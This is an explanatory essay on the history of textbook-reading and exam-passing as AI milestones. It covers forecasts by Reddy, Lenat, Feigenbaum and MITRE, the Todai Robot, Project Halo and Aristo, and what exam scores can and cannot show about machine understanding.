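# Textbook Reading and Exam Passing as AI Milestones: What Was Forecast, What Happened, and What It Teaches AGI Forecasting

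## Why would reading a textbook or passing an exam show that a machine understands?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long proposed that learning a subject from its textbook, or passing an exam meant for people, would be a sign that a machine understands what it reads. People treat both as milestones, meaning signs of progress towards a larger goal. That goal is now usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ. Until 2019, researchers built programs specially for exams, and those programs struggled even with tests for schoolchildren. Over the next few years, general language models passed nearly every exam that people gave them. These models are neural networks that developers train to predict text on a very large corpus and that people then use for many tasks.

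Passing an exam shows that a machine understands only if we can infer that ability from its score. This inference needs to be stated explicitly when the candidate is a machine, though people usually leave it unstated for a seventeen-year-old.

### One book, or any means at all

Students mostly pass exams by reading textbooks, which makes it easy to treat the two milestones as one. They test different things.

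In the textbook milestone, a system that does not know a subject reads one book about it and then answers questions on it. *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988) posed roughly this task as a challenge to the field, asking for a system that could read a chapter and answer the questions at its end. A proper test measures how much the system learns from the book, so it needs scores from both before and after the reading.

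To meet the exam milestone, a system only has to reach the pass mark set for humans. It could do so using rules that engineers wrote by hand, or by training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Such a system could pass a chemistry exam and still learn nothing from a new chapter on an unfamiliar subject. It is also possible for a system to learn well from one chapter but fail an exam that covers material outside it.

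*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) states this distinction in general terms, separating skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that developers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like, regardless of how well it generalises. An exam score on its own measures skill. The textbook milestone comes closer to measuring skill acquisition, but one book would not satisfy Chollet, who wanted to see acquisition across a broad range of tasks.

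In the 2010s, reading a textbook and passing an exam seemed more closely linked than they do now. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016), Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni, who were building an exam program called Aristo at the Allen Institute for AI, granted that standardized tests do not directly test textbook reading. But attempts to encode the necessary knowledge by hand had failed, so they thought passing would arguably require breakthroughs in machine reading. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that Aristo could work out that a rabbit's fur is thickest in winter by combining a fact from a fourth-grade study guide, that bears grow thicker pelts in winter, with the fact that rabbits are mammals. A program could earn the same mark without making that inference if its training text included many remarks about rabbits' winter coats.

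### From a pass mark to understanding

The inference runs as follows.

1. A person who passes the exam has certain abilities: knowledge of the subject, a grasp of what each question asks, and the reasoning that gets from one to the other.
2. The exam samples those abilities, so that a few dozen questions can stand in for the many others that the examiners might have asked.
3. The link between passing and having those abilities holds for machines as it does for people.

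If all three premises are true, a machine that passes has the abilities, and "understands" is fair shorthand for having them. The first two premises concern people, and schools rely on them every year. The later evidence tests the third. That premise fails if a model has already seen the questions or has a trick for picking the right option, and it becomes doubtful if exam success does not carry over to other work.

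A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An exam becomes a benchmark once somebody runs programs on it. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about. Kearns (2026) observed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

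Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores predict performance on something other than the test. A test can have one without the other. A vocabulary quiz, for example, might predict who will do well at law school without measuring legal reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. It found that 38.2 percent of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material, and that only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

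A held-out test consists of questions that developers keep apart from everything they use to build or tune a system. It guards against plain memorisation, but it can't establish the third premise, because a program may have learned a trick that works on every question of that type, including new ones.

The third premise could be made true by definition. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) came close to doing this in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, which proposed that AI should largely be the building of systems that do well on psychological tests. They defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all the established and validated tests of human intelligence, so passing a single exam would not be enough.

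In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) objected that tests for people assume the candidate is more than a collection of special-purpose routines for answering common test questions. That is obviously true of a person, or even an ape, but a computer could be just such a collection and get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else.

Chollet explained why a person's skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used such an ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. If a machine acquired the skill in another way, its skill is not evidence of that ability.

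Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compared the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They also gave the third premise a precise form, which statisticians call measurement invariance. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the underlying trait, y some level of that trait, and g a group of test takers. The test is invariant for that group if

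F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y, where F is the distribution of answers. In words, candidates with the same amount of the trait should give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. If that fails, equal scores need not mean equal traits.

A correct exam answer can be decent evidence that a child understands science but hardly any evidence that a program does. For example, New York's fourth-grade science exam includes a question on the word for the movement of soil by wind or water. A child who picks "erosion" has probably followed the lessons and is likely to know other things from them. Clark and Etzioni themselves class this question among those a program can answer by looking up text.

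Sühr and colleagues' worked example was about personality questionnaires, so their argument shifts the burden of proof for school exams but does not show that exams fail. Even if invariance failed, the scores could still be useful, because a machine might solve problems in a quite inhuman way and still have exam results that predict what it can do elsewhere. Whether they do is a question of predictive validity, which only evidence from outside the exam can answer.

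### The appeal of exams

Clark and Etzioni wanted a test that was clearly measurable, graded in difficulty, hard to game, ambitious but not hopeless, and motivating. School exams did well on these criteria, and outsiders had already written them. Clark and Etzioni warned that researchers who write their own common-sense questions tend to test their own idea of common sense. Exams also came with human scores for comparison, and anyone who had been to school knew what passing one meant.

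The claim that exams were hard to game rested on the variety of their questions. Clark and Etzioni gave two arithmetic problems as an example. In one, a school's basketball team won 5 games and lost 3, and the question is how many it played. In the other, John had 8 balloons and lost 2, and the question is how many he has now. Both contain the word "lost", but the first requires addition and the second subtraction, so a rule based on that word alone would get one of them wrong. Clark and Etzioni added that 45 to 65 percent of the questions in New York's science exams, depending on the exam, needed a diagram, which no text search could supply. But the science scores they reported for Aristo came only from multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which weakens that point.

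Two years earlier, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had considered much the same list of advantages in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) and judged most of them minor or illusory. He accepted that researchers who set their own tests have a conflict of interest, but he expected this to distort results less than borrowing tests made for people. He saw little use in comparing programs with people by score, because an AI program has no mental age and may calculate better than any human one minute and blunder worse than any human the next. He also noticed that the New York exam used very similar problems from year to year, so a program built on some years' exams and tested on others would score unrealistically high.

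Davis thought the only serious advantage of testing AI with exams was that the public understands them, and he saw this as a drawback too. In 2013 researchers ran a program called ConceptNet on part of an IQ test for young children, and a headline announced a system as smart as a four-year-old. Davis replied that a four-year-old can make up stories, chat and invent words, none of which ConceptNet could do.

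### What any fool knows

Davis's main objection was that exams leave out what everyone already knows. Examiners write for people, so they ask about what people find difficult, because a question that every candidate gets right doesn't help tell candidates apart. No exam asks whether a watermelon will fit in a sandwich bag, or whether you could make it fit by folding it. This does no harm when the candidates are people, since anyone who has mastered the hard parts almost certainly knows the easy parts too, but it may badly mislead us about a program. Davis could easily imagine one that manipulated the equations of general relativity without understanding how things work in the ordinary world.

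Clark and Etzioni agreed that exams seldom test obvious knowledge directly, but replied that a candidate often needs it to reach a less obvious answer. One fourth-grade question describes two identical plants, one near a sunny window and one in a dark room, and asks what the experiment tests. To answer "light", a candidate has to know, among other things, that a plant you put near a window is then near the window.

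Both sides also discussed a question from New York's 2011 exam that illustrates their disagreement. A student notices that a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. Is this because the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction? The answer key gives "less friction".

According to Clark and Etzioni, answering the bicycle question reliably requires picturing two situations, comparing them, and applying a simple chain of cause and effect to both, in which a smoother road reduces friction and less friction increases speed. It also requires knowing that bicycles move and that riding propels them, so even a dull-looking question depends on quite a lot of everyday knowledge.

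Davis thought the physics was wrong. With very little friction, as on ice, you can hardly ride a bicycle. Once there is enough friction to stop the wheel slipping, more should hardly matter, because the wheel rolls. Rough roads are slow because the bicycle keeps going up and down. A student or program that knew the correct physics would lose the mark.

Each reading has some merit. A candidate could reach "less friction" the way Clark and Etzioni describe, and most children probably do something similar. But a program could also reach it because "smooth" and "friction" often appear together in text, without anything in it that corresponds to a bicycle. Both would earn the same mark. A follow-up question about riding on an icy road might distinguish them, but a school exam has little reason to include one because any child could answer it.

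Faulty answer keys remain a problem in tests well above fourth-grade level. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in every one, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. The leading models were better at well-posed physics problems than their published scores suggested.

In a follow-up paper, *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015), Davis conceded that exams do sometimes test obvious knowledge implicitly, but only sporadically and with poor coverage. That seems right. Clark and Etzioni had shown that exams test some common sense, but not that they sample it well. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in a much harder exam, the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy,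 and a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

Davis's remedy was to write tests that are easy for people and hard for computers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a set of 544 questions. It includes only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development and that at least three of four people had solved in their original form. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. A stricter measure grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave credit only if a model got all four variants right on four tries each. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. Human volunteers scored 90.8 percent on the original questions, but they answered each one only once, so there is no human score on the stricter measure.

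These results suggest that leading models now have most of ordinary common sense, at least on a given try, but don't apply it reliably. Across the 18 models in the study, 73 percent of wrong answers came from visual perception, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

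## Who named these milestones, and when did they expect them to be reached?

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set the textbook challenge in 1988, in his presidential address to AAAI, a society for AI research. His other grand challenges included a chess machine that could beat the world champion and a car that avoids accidents. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) reviews the list and gives a first-year physics textbook as the example. The challenge came under the heading of self-organizing systems, meaning machines that learn by perceiving and discovering things for themselves. A companion task was to assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic do it.

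Reddy restated the challenge in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2003 and set the pass mark at 80 to 90 percent of the questions at the end of a chapter. One chapter mattered because a machine able to read one book could in principle read them all. That holds only if the machine's ability doesn't depend on the particular book. Developers who spent a year preparing a program for one physics textbook might reach 90 percent on it and still have a program that failed on an accounting textbook.

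According to Mani, Reddy set the 1988 challenges for the following thirty years, so the deadline was 2018. This may not have been a forecast. In *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) argued that adding a prize and a time limit to a challenge speeds up progress, and a deadline set for that purpose is weaker evidence of what the person setting it expects. By then, Reddy was also describing the challenge differently, as understanding science textbooks "by taking an exam". Reddy counted it as met by Aristo, which had passed a school exam but had not learned a new subject from one book.

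### Reading as a way to build knowledge

Douglas Lenat had a more practical reason for wanting machines to read, which was that they could then acquire knowledge automatically. In September 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge, the kind Davis later found missing from exams, by hand in a formal language that a program could reason with. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat argued that the lack of such a knowledge base was the main bottleneck to automatic learning. For example, to follow "She left the ice cream in the sun and had to wash the car seat", a reader must already know that ice cream melts.

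Cyc's staff would enter knowledge by hand until the program could learn by reading. Lenat planned the switch for 1994, ten years after the project began. Lenat (1995) described the same sequence, in which staff would write about a million axioms and Cyc would then, from the mid-1990s, gather knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. This is the earliest dated expectation of machine reading among the proposals here, but Lenat set no test for whether Cyc had met it.

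*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposed a test. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had pioneered expert systems, programs that match specialists in a narrow field, and had concluded from them that knowledge matters far more than clever reasoning. Feigenbaum noted that the university's mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but that in a medical emergency one would still want the doctors from its medical school.

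Because building knowledge bases by hand was slow, Feigenbaum proposed that a program should do most of it by reading. People would first encode a beginner's understanding of a field from a good elementary text, such as an introduction to molecular biology. The program would then read the next text in the field and add to what it had. People could answer its queries and correct its mistakes, as long as their changes made up no more than 10 percent of the symbolic structures in the knowledge base. That would make the work roughly ten times faster. People could still supply most of the hard parts within this limit, because correcting a misunderstood principle would count the same as adding a missing definition.

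Feigenbaum suggested measuring progress against the stages of a human education, from the end of a college major through a master's degree to a PhD. The final goal was a variant of the Turing test. A member of one of the US National Academies would question two hidden players, a fellow member and a computer, about their shared field. The test would be run in three fields, and the computer would succeed if the judge in at least one field could not reliably tell the players apart. The organisers could let everyone use the field's jargon, so that a poor command of ordinary English would not decide the result.

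Feigenbaum gave no date for the reading challenge. The only date in the essay is for a more distant goal, an "ultraintelligent" computer that produces theories no human has reached. Feigenbaum guessed that if researchers seriously attacked the problems behind the test, the journal could publish some of that computer's results in its 100th anniversary issue, in the early 2050s.

### The SAT in 10 to 20 years

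A machine had already scored high on an exam in one narrow subject, plane geometry. Feigenbaum recalled that a 1950s program by Herbert Gelernter outscored all of the thousands of high-school students who took the same standardized test. An exam covering many topics in ordinary English was a harder problem.

In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was looking for grand challenges in what it called cognitive systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, proposed four in *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005): a treasure hunt for robots, a program that writes reports on any subject, a program that takes the SAT, and a program that learns from a textbook. Selmer Bringsjord, who had co-written the proposal to define intelligence by test scores, helped develop the SAT challenge.

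The goal was to reach the 50th percentile of the high-school students who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, in the same year. Each system had to fit on one laptop, with whatever data its developers could store there and no internet connection. Everyone would leave the room five minutes before the start. The system would then work through ten timed sections in 3 hours and 45 minutes, and its developers could return only during breaks, to restart it if it had crashed. The College Board, which runs the SAT, would mark the answers as usual. MITRE suggested a prize of $1 million. A system that fell short overall would earn $250,000 for each section in which it reached the 50th percentile.

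MITRE thought this should be possible in 10 to 20 years "if enough resources are committed to the task", which means between 2015 and 2025. The exception was the essay, which it thought was probably beyond any system for the next 20 years. An essay writer has to take a position and support it from reading or experience, and MITRE considered the mix of knowledge, reasoning and language generation this required close to science fiction. A 2005 system could count on one point out of six from each of the two judges by turning the essay question into a statement, but earning more would be very hard for many years. A system that couldn't write anything useful could still win the prize by doing well on the other questions.

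MITRE also called the SAT "typically a non-gameable proxy" for problems that need knowledge, reasoning and communication. Its staff tested how far a few tricks would go. For three fill-in-the-blank questions, they searched Google for phrases containing each possible answer, and the right answer got the most hits only once. They also ran 23 questions about sentence errors through Microsoft Word's grammar checker, which handled about a third of them correctly. On 15 questions about improving a sentence, the checker made no useful suggestions and got credit for at most two, where the sentence needed no change.

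These checks were reasonable but very small, and they covered only the tricks available in 2005. MITRE called the test hard to game, but it expected statistical systems trained on large amounts of text to answer the vocabulary questions fairly easily by learning which words go together, with little or no understanding of language. It thought similar training might work for the sentence-improvement questions too. MITRE didn't regard that as cheating, since people probably also choose the version that sounds right.

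MITRE rated the types of question on a sample SAT by how hard they would be for a computer. Adding up the raw points for each rating gives the following:

| Difficulty for a computer | Math | Writing | Critical Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 25 | 17 | 8 | 50 |
| Moderate | 10 | 18 | 20 | 48 |
| Difficult | 22 | 6 | 7 | 35 |
| Very difficult | 1 | 12 | 31 | 44 |

The essay accounts for the 12 very difficult points in Writing. The 31 very difficult points in Critical Reading come from questions about things like an author's tone or purpose. The two easier groups make up 98 of the 177 points, and MITRE worried that a system might win by getting nearly all of those and few others. It suggested that DARPA might need to require a minimum score in each section.

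MITRE was more cautious about predictive validity. Colleges use the SAT as one sign of a student's aptitude for higher education, but people disputed how well it predicts even that, and there were no data on how well it predicts what a computer can do. The military did not need machines that take multiple-choice tests, and real problems seldom come with a list of answers that is certain to include the right one. MITRE told DARPA that the agency would be gambling that the technology would prove equally useful elsewhere.

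As the next best thing, MITRE went through the test and matched each kind of question to an ability that DARPA wanted. It suggested, for example, that a system good at the hardest reading questions would have many parts that intelligence analysts could use. In making these matches, MITRE assumed that a machine would answer the questions the way a person does.

### A textbook on an unknown subject

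MITRE's textbook challenge came out of a one-day workshop in June 2005, which Lynette Hirschman of MITRE organised with Michael Witbrock of Cycorp, the company behind Cyc. The participants worked out how to run Reddy's idea as a competition.

Entrants would not know the subject in advance. Before the course began, a system could download anything from the web, but the organisers would then cut it off from the network. It would have a fixed time to read the first chapter, and could then question a human teacher in ordinary language in a virtual classroom. All the systems would receive every question and answer. They would then take a test on the chapter, which the teacher would mark. Systems that scored below a threshold would be eliminated, and the rest could ask about their results before going on to the next chapter. Later tests could also cover earlier material.

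Most of these rules block a way to pass without learning. Keeping the subject secret stops developers from preparing for one book, so the competition would test Reddy's claim about reading all such books. Without network access, a system cannot search the web for a matching question and answer or ask a person in a chat room. Limits on classroom time stop a system from extracting a ready-made knowledge base from the teacher bit by bit.

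The organisers wanted systems with no prior knowledge of the subject, but the download rule did not ensure this, and they relied mainly on keeping the subject secret. A system that had already learned from much of the web would know something about almost any school subject, even if its developers did not know which one would be chosen. A test before the first chapter would have revealed this knowledge, but the rules did not include one.

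MITRE attached three milestones to the challenge:

- In year 1, systems would read a book written for the purpose, *A Young Computer's First Reader*, in simple English and on a restricted subject.
- By year 5, the winning system would score at least 65 percent in a course for ten-year-olds.
- By year 10, a system would read a college-level textbook and score at least 85 percent of human performance on a standardized test. If students averaged 80 points, it would need 68.

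Counted from 2005, the last two dates are 2010 and 2015. They don't fit well with the SAT timetable in the same report. A machine was supposed to learn a college subject from a book nearly as well as a student by 2015, but MITRE thought 2015 was also the earliest a machine might manage an average SAT score. Different groups drew up the two challenges, and the workshop's dates look more like stages in a research plan than predictions. The SAT estimate is closer to a forecast, though it depended on funding. For the next financial year, MITRE proposed only three staff-months of work on the SAT challenge and six on the first reader.

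DARPA sponsored a small programme to find out whether a machine could acquire knowledge from text by itself. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*, by Curtis, Baxter, Witbrock and colleagues, describes the resulting prototype. The team built it on Cyc's hand-written knowledge, much as Lenat had planned.

### The University of Tokyo by 2021

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project, named after the short form of "University of Tokyo" in Japanese. Its goals were to score highly on the national university admissions test by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam by 2021.

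The two dates correspond to the two stages of admission. *The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014) explained that candidates first take a national multiple-choice test in seven subjects, and need about 80 percent to go on to the University of Tokyo's written exam in four subjects. More than half a million people take the national test each year, and the university admits roughly the top 0.5 percent. MITRE had allowed 10 to 20 years for a machine to match the average SAT candidate, so the Japanese project was attempting something much harder in ten years.

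Its organisers did not expect to reach the goal by looking up facts. In February 2011 IBM's Watson had beaten a human champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, largely by finding the right name or term for a clue. Arai and Matsuzaki found that fewer than 10 percent of the problems on the national test were of that kind. Summarising a text accounted for more than 20 percent of the national test and more than half of the written exam.

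Noriko Arai and Takuya Matsuzaki accepted that an entrance exam might be a poor test of genuine intelligence. They chose it because the Japanese public agrees that such exams measure what students have achieved, and because employers treat the results as a sign of a candidate's worth. They wanted to know which skills people would still have an advantage in once machines entered the labour market. This question requires much less of an exam than Reddy's challenge did. If a cheap program can earn the marks that get a graduate hired, those marks may lose some of their value to the graduate even if the program understands nothing. Knowing which subjects the program failed could also help schools decide what to teach.

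## How did programs built for exams work, and where did they stop?

In Reddy's challenge, a machine reads a chapter and then answers the questions at the end. Early programs attempted only to answer the questions. People read the chapter, wrote its content as rules, and translated each question into the same notation. The program then worked out the answer.

### People read, the program calculates

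Herbert Simon was a psychologist as well as a founder of AI, and in the 1970s he and his wife Dorothea studied how people solve physics problems. *Individual differences in solving physics problems* (Simon and Simon, 1978) analysed how one expert and one novice thought aloud while working on simple problems about motion. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980), which both Simons co-wrote, described two computer models, one imitating more competent solvers and the other less competent ones.

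Such models consist of production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition holds. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, explained how the rules choose formulas. Suppose a car speeds up steadily from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds, and the question is how far it travels. A person enters the starting speed u, the final speed v and the time t as known, and the distance s as wanted. The program also has two formulas, in which a is the acceleration:

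v = u + at

s = ut + ½at²

One possible rule is to look for a formula with exactly one unknown quantity and mark that quantity as known. The first formula lacks only a, so the program marks a as known. The second formula then lacks only s, and the problem is solved. Experts tended to work forward like this. The novice worked backward, starting with a formula that contains the wanted quantity. Here that is the second formula, which can't be used without a, so finding a becomes the new goal, and the first formula supplies it. Both methods give 111 metres.

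Neither rule mentions a car. Whoever entered the numbers had already decided which speed came first and that the acceleration was constant. Chi and colleagues noted that experts usually analyse the situation before they retrieve any equations, and that the models generally left out this stage. This omission was reasonable in research on how people choose equations, but it excluded most of what Reddy meant by reading.

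Project Halo applied the same division of labour to a real exam syllabus. Vulcan, owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, sponsored it as a step towards a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge. A six-month pilot began in 2002, and Vulcan published the results in 2004. Three teams, from SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise, had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages came from the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP), a set of college-level courses and exams for American high-school students.

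This took a lot of human work. For SRI's system, four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary. Engineers then encoded the summary in a formal language, as about 150 laws and 65 terms, and tested the encoding every day. After the four months, Vulcan locked the three systems away and released 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions by hand, and a committee checked that no translation added or left out information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers.

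*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports pilot scores of 30 to 50 percent. Vulcan compared the best result to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, slightly above the human average of 2.82. But that comparison assumes the program would have done equally well on the rest of the syllabus, which nobody had encoded. Each team's work cost roughly $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, encoding a thousand-page textbook would cost about $10 million.

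The pilot also tested Lenat's idea that a large store of everyday knowledge would make new subjects easier to add. Cycorp built on Cyc, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than those of the other two teams, but the company could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. All three systems also failed to explain the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula, which a beginner could do. They had the relevant facts but no method for stating a difference.

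Vulcan next tried to cut the cost by having scientists enter the knowledge without programmers. In the resulting system, AURA, they drew diagrams linking concepts such as "cell" and "nucleus", and the software turned the diagrams into logic. Gunning and colleagues reported that a biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, and that the system then answered 47 percent of new biology questions. It later reached 75 percent with knowledge entered by a team of three biologists. The chemistry version answered only 18 percent of new questions, partly because its author had tuned it too closely to the sample questions.

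People still had to reword the questions. One question described a cell seen through an electron microscope, with a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and gave four options for what it probably was. The person asking had to leave out the microscope, which was irrelevant, and turn each option into a yes-or-no question. Some questioners simplified so much that the system could answer correctly without making all the inferences the original required. The questioners also knew the right answers, so Gunning and colleagues treated the scores as an upper bound on what more typical users would get.

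AURA's designers left out automatic reading because they didn't expect any technique to translate a textbook into logic accurately enough. Halo therefore provides decent evidence about how far a program can reason from a textbook's contents, but hardly any about whether one can extract those contents from the book.

### The Todai robot

The Todai robot was software, and it had to do more of the reading itself, although people still marked up the structure of the exam papers before the programs received them. *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), an issue of the National Institute of Informatics' magazine *NII Today*, described a different method for each group of subjects.

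In mathematics, the program parsed each sentence, combined the sentences into a logical statement of the whole problem, and rewrote that statement as a formula that an algebra program could solve. The rewriting was the hard part because a word-by-word translation often produced a formula too long for any solver to finish, even when the problem was easy for a student. Arai and Matsuzaki reported that the system could solve about half of the entrance-exam problems that could be written in its main type of formula.

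Physics questions went to a simulator. For a question about a weight on a spring, the program would set up a virtual spring, run it with various settings, and choose the answer closest to the simulated result. Existing simulators could handle motion and electricity, but waves and heat needed another approach.

History is harder for a computer than its dependence on memory suggests, because most of the questions require picking the true statement from several, and the statements rarely match the wording of a textbook. The researchers relied on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one passage implies another. In one example from NII Today, the source passage says that people used to date the start of the Kamakura shogunate, a military government, to 1192, but that the leading theory now puts its effective formation in 1185. To confirm that the shogunate began in Japan in the 12th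 century, the program has to treat "formed" and "began" as equivalent here, place 1185 in the 12th century, and locate Kamakura in Japan.

In 2013 the robot took a mock version of the national admissions test and scored 387 out of 900, against a student average of 459.5. It scored above average in Japanese history and in world history, where it got 58 out of 100 and the average was 46.6. In English it got 52 out of 200, far below the average of 88.3. Arai and Matsuzaki attributed its mistakes to problems that required deep reading, common sense or an understanding of the situation. Even so, the cram school that supplied the test judged that the robot could get into 404 of Japan's 744 private universities.

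Two years later it scored 511 out of 950, against an average of 416. Conn (2015), in *Improving AI's IQ*, reported that it still struggled most with physics, which the researchers blamed on the complicated language of the questions. In 2016 it did better than about 80 percent of students on a mock exam, but that was still well short of the standard for admission to the University of Tokyo, and Arai suspended the attempt in November.

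The Japan Times reported her reasons. She had learned that raising the English score further would take 15 billion patterns of conversation data, and she didn't think that was worth the money. She also felt that the project had done its job of finding out what AI could and could not do. She said she had doubted from the start that the robot would get in, although about 85 percent of the AI researchers she asked had expected it to pass by the 2021 deadline.

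Her explanation for the robot's limits was that it found answers without grasping what the questions meant. It picked out key words and searched textbooks, dictionaries, past papers and Wikipedia for the most likely answer. It even wrote essays by selecting sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia, arranging them and smoothing the result, and these were better than most students' essays. But if it was given a sentence about how latitude affects the length of summer days in Europe and Japan, it could not work out which place has longer winter nights. (The newspaper printed the sentence with Europe's summer days as the shorter ones, which is backwards.)

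This was a fair description of the 2016 robot but a less reliable guide to what machines could do, since general language models later passed the University of Tokyo's exam. Arai had recognized the importance of data by 2013, when she told NII Today that accuracy improves only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain requires multiplying the data. Academic institutions in Japan could not easily collect that much, and twenty years of entrance exams provided very little. She therefore called the project a hedge, a search for ways to reason accurately from small data while most of the field relied on large data.

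The robot's essays made Arai wonder how well the students could read. She gave 15,000 junior-high and high-school pupils short passages and asked them to choose the phrase that best described the meaning. According to The Japan Times, she said the results strongly suggested that many of them did not understand their textbooks.

The usual argument for the exam milestone assumes that a person who passes understands the subject. If she is right, some pupils may be passing by matching key words, much as the robot did. Her test doesn't establish this, because the newspaper didn't report whether the pupils who misread the passages were also passing their exams. But it does give a reason to check whether people who pass understand the subject.

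### Aristo's eight solvers

Yusuke Miyao, one of the leaders of the Todai project, thought elementary-school exams would be harder for a machine than the University of Tokyo's because they depend more on common sense. His example was a factory that builds 3 cars a day and needs to build 12. A child sees at once that you divide 12 by 3, but computers of the time could solve integrals far more easily. The Allen Institute started with exams at this younger level when it launched Aristo in 2014.

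Aristo received its questions exactly as the examiners had written them, with no rewording. By 2019 it had eight separate programs, called solvers, and combined their scores for each option:

- Three used text search and statistics. One looked for a sentence that stated the answer, one measured how often words from the question and the option occur together, and one linked everyday words to scientific terms.
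- Three used some form of reasoning. One joined short facts into a chain, one judged whether retrieved sentences implied an answer, and one handled questions about how more of one thing affects another.
- Two used language models that the developers had trained further on exam questions.

One example question asks which object in our solar system reflects light and is a satellite that orbits one planet. The options are the Moon, Earth, Mercury and the Sun.

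The text-search solver adds each option to the question in turn and sends the combined text to a search engine. It scores the option by how closely the best sentence matches. If the collection it searches contains a sentence like "The Moon is a satellite that orbits Earth and reflects light from the Sun", the Moon should easily score highest. If those facts are in separate sentences, the solver can't combine them, and a sentence about sunlight in the solar system might give the Sun a higher score.

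The fact-joining solver can combine them. Its developers used software to break text into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. For the Moon, it finds that the Moon is a large natural satellite, the Moon orbits planets, planets and moons reflect light, and planets and moons are among the primary objects in the solar system. Together, these statements cover nearly everything in the question. The solver looks for the best-connected network of statements for each option and picks the option with the strongest network. Earth might connect to "reflects light", but it would have no link to "orbits a planet".

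The language-model solvers don't build an explicit chain. They use BERT and RoBERTa, two models that had learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. The developers trained them further, first on reading-comprehension exams and then on science questions, though they used two versions of RoBERTa and skipped the first step for one of them. For each option i, the solver gives the model some retrieved sentences, the question and that option, and gets back a single number sᵢ. It converts the numbers into probabilities with

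pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and chooses the option with the highest one. Training adjusts the model so that the right option gets a higher probability. Nobody writes a rule about moons or satellites at any point.

This method could fail even when it retrieved the right information. Another question asked how long the Moon takes to orbit Earth, with 7, 30, 90 and 365 days as the options. The solver retrieved several sentences that gave the time as 27.3 days, but chose 365.

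### What the 91.6 percent covered

On eighth-grade science questions from New York's Regents exams, Aristo scored 36.4 percent in 2014, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Progress elsewhere was also slow. The best entry in the Allen Institute's prize contest for eighth-grade science, which ended in 2016, scored 59.3 percent. Aristo had reached 73.1 percent by 2018, and a year later it scored 91.6 percent. The two language-model solvers accounted for most of that last gain. The same system scored 83.5 percent on the twelfth-grade questions without retuning.

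Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half of the exam consists of questions that need both a diagram and a written answer. Aristo's score of 91.6 percent comes from 119 questions, of which it got 109 right. With so few questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate 91.6 from 88 percent. The gain over 2018 is still much too large to be chance.

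The developers had kept the 119 questions separate from the training questions. They also tested Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which were written after the project began and were not in their question sets. It averaged 93.3 percent for eighth grade and 92.8 percent for fourth grade. These scores are good evidence that the developers had not simply tuned the system to old exams. They are a weaker answer to Davis's complaint that New York sets very similar problems every year, since a system could do well on each new exam and still be limited to problems of that kind. On a separate set of harder science questions from across the United States, Aristo scored 64.3 percent.

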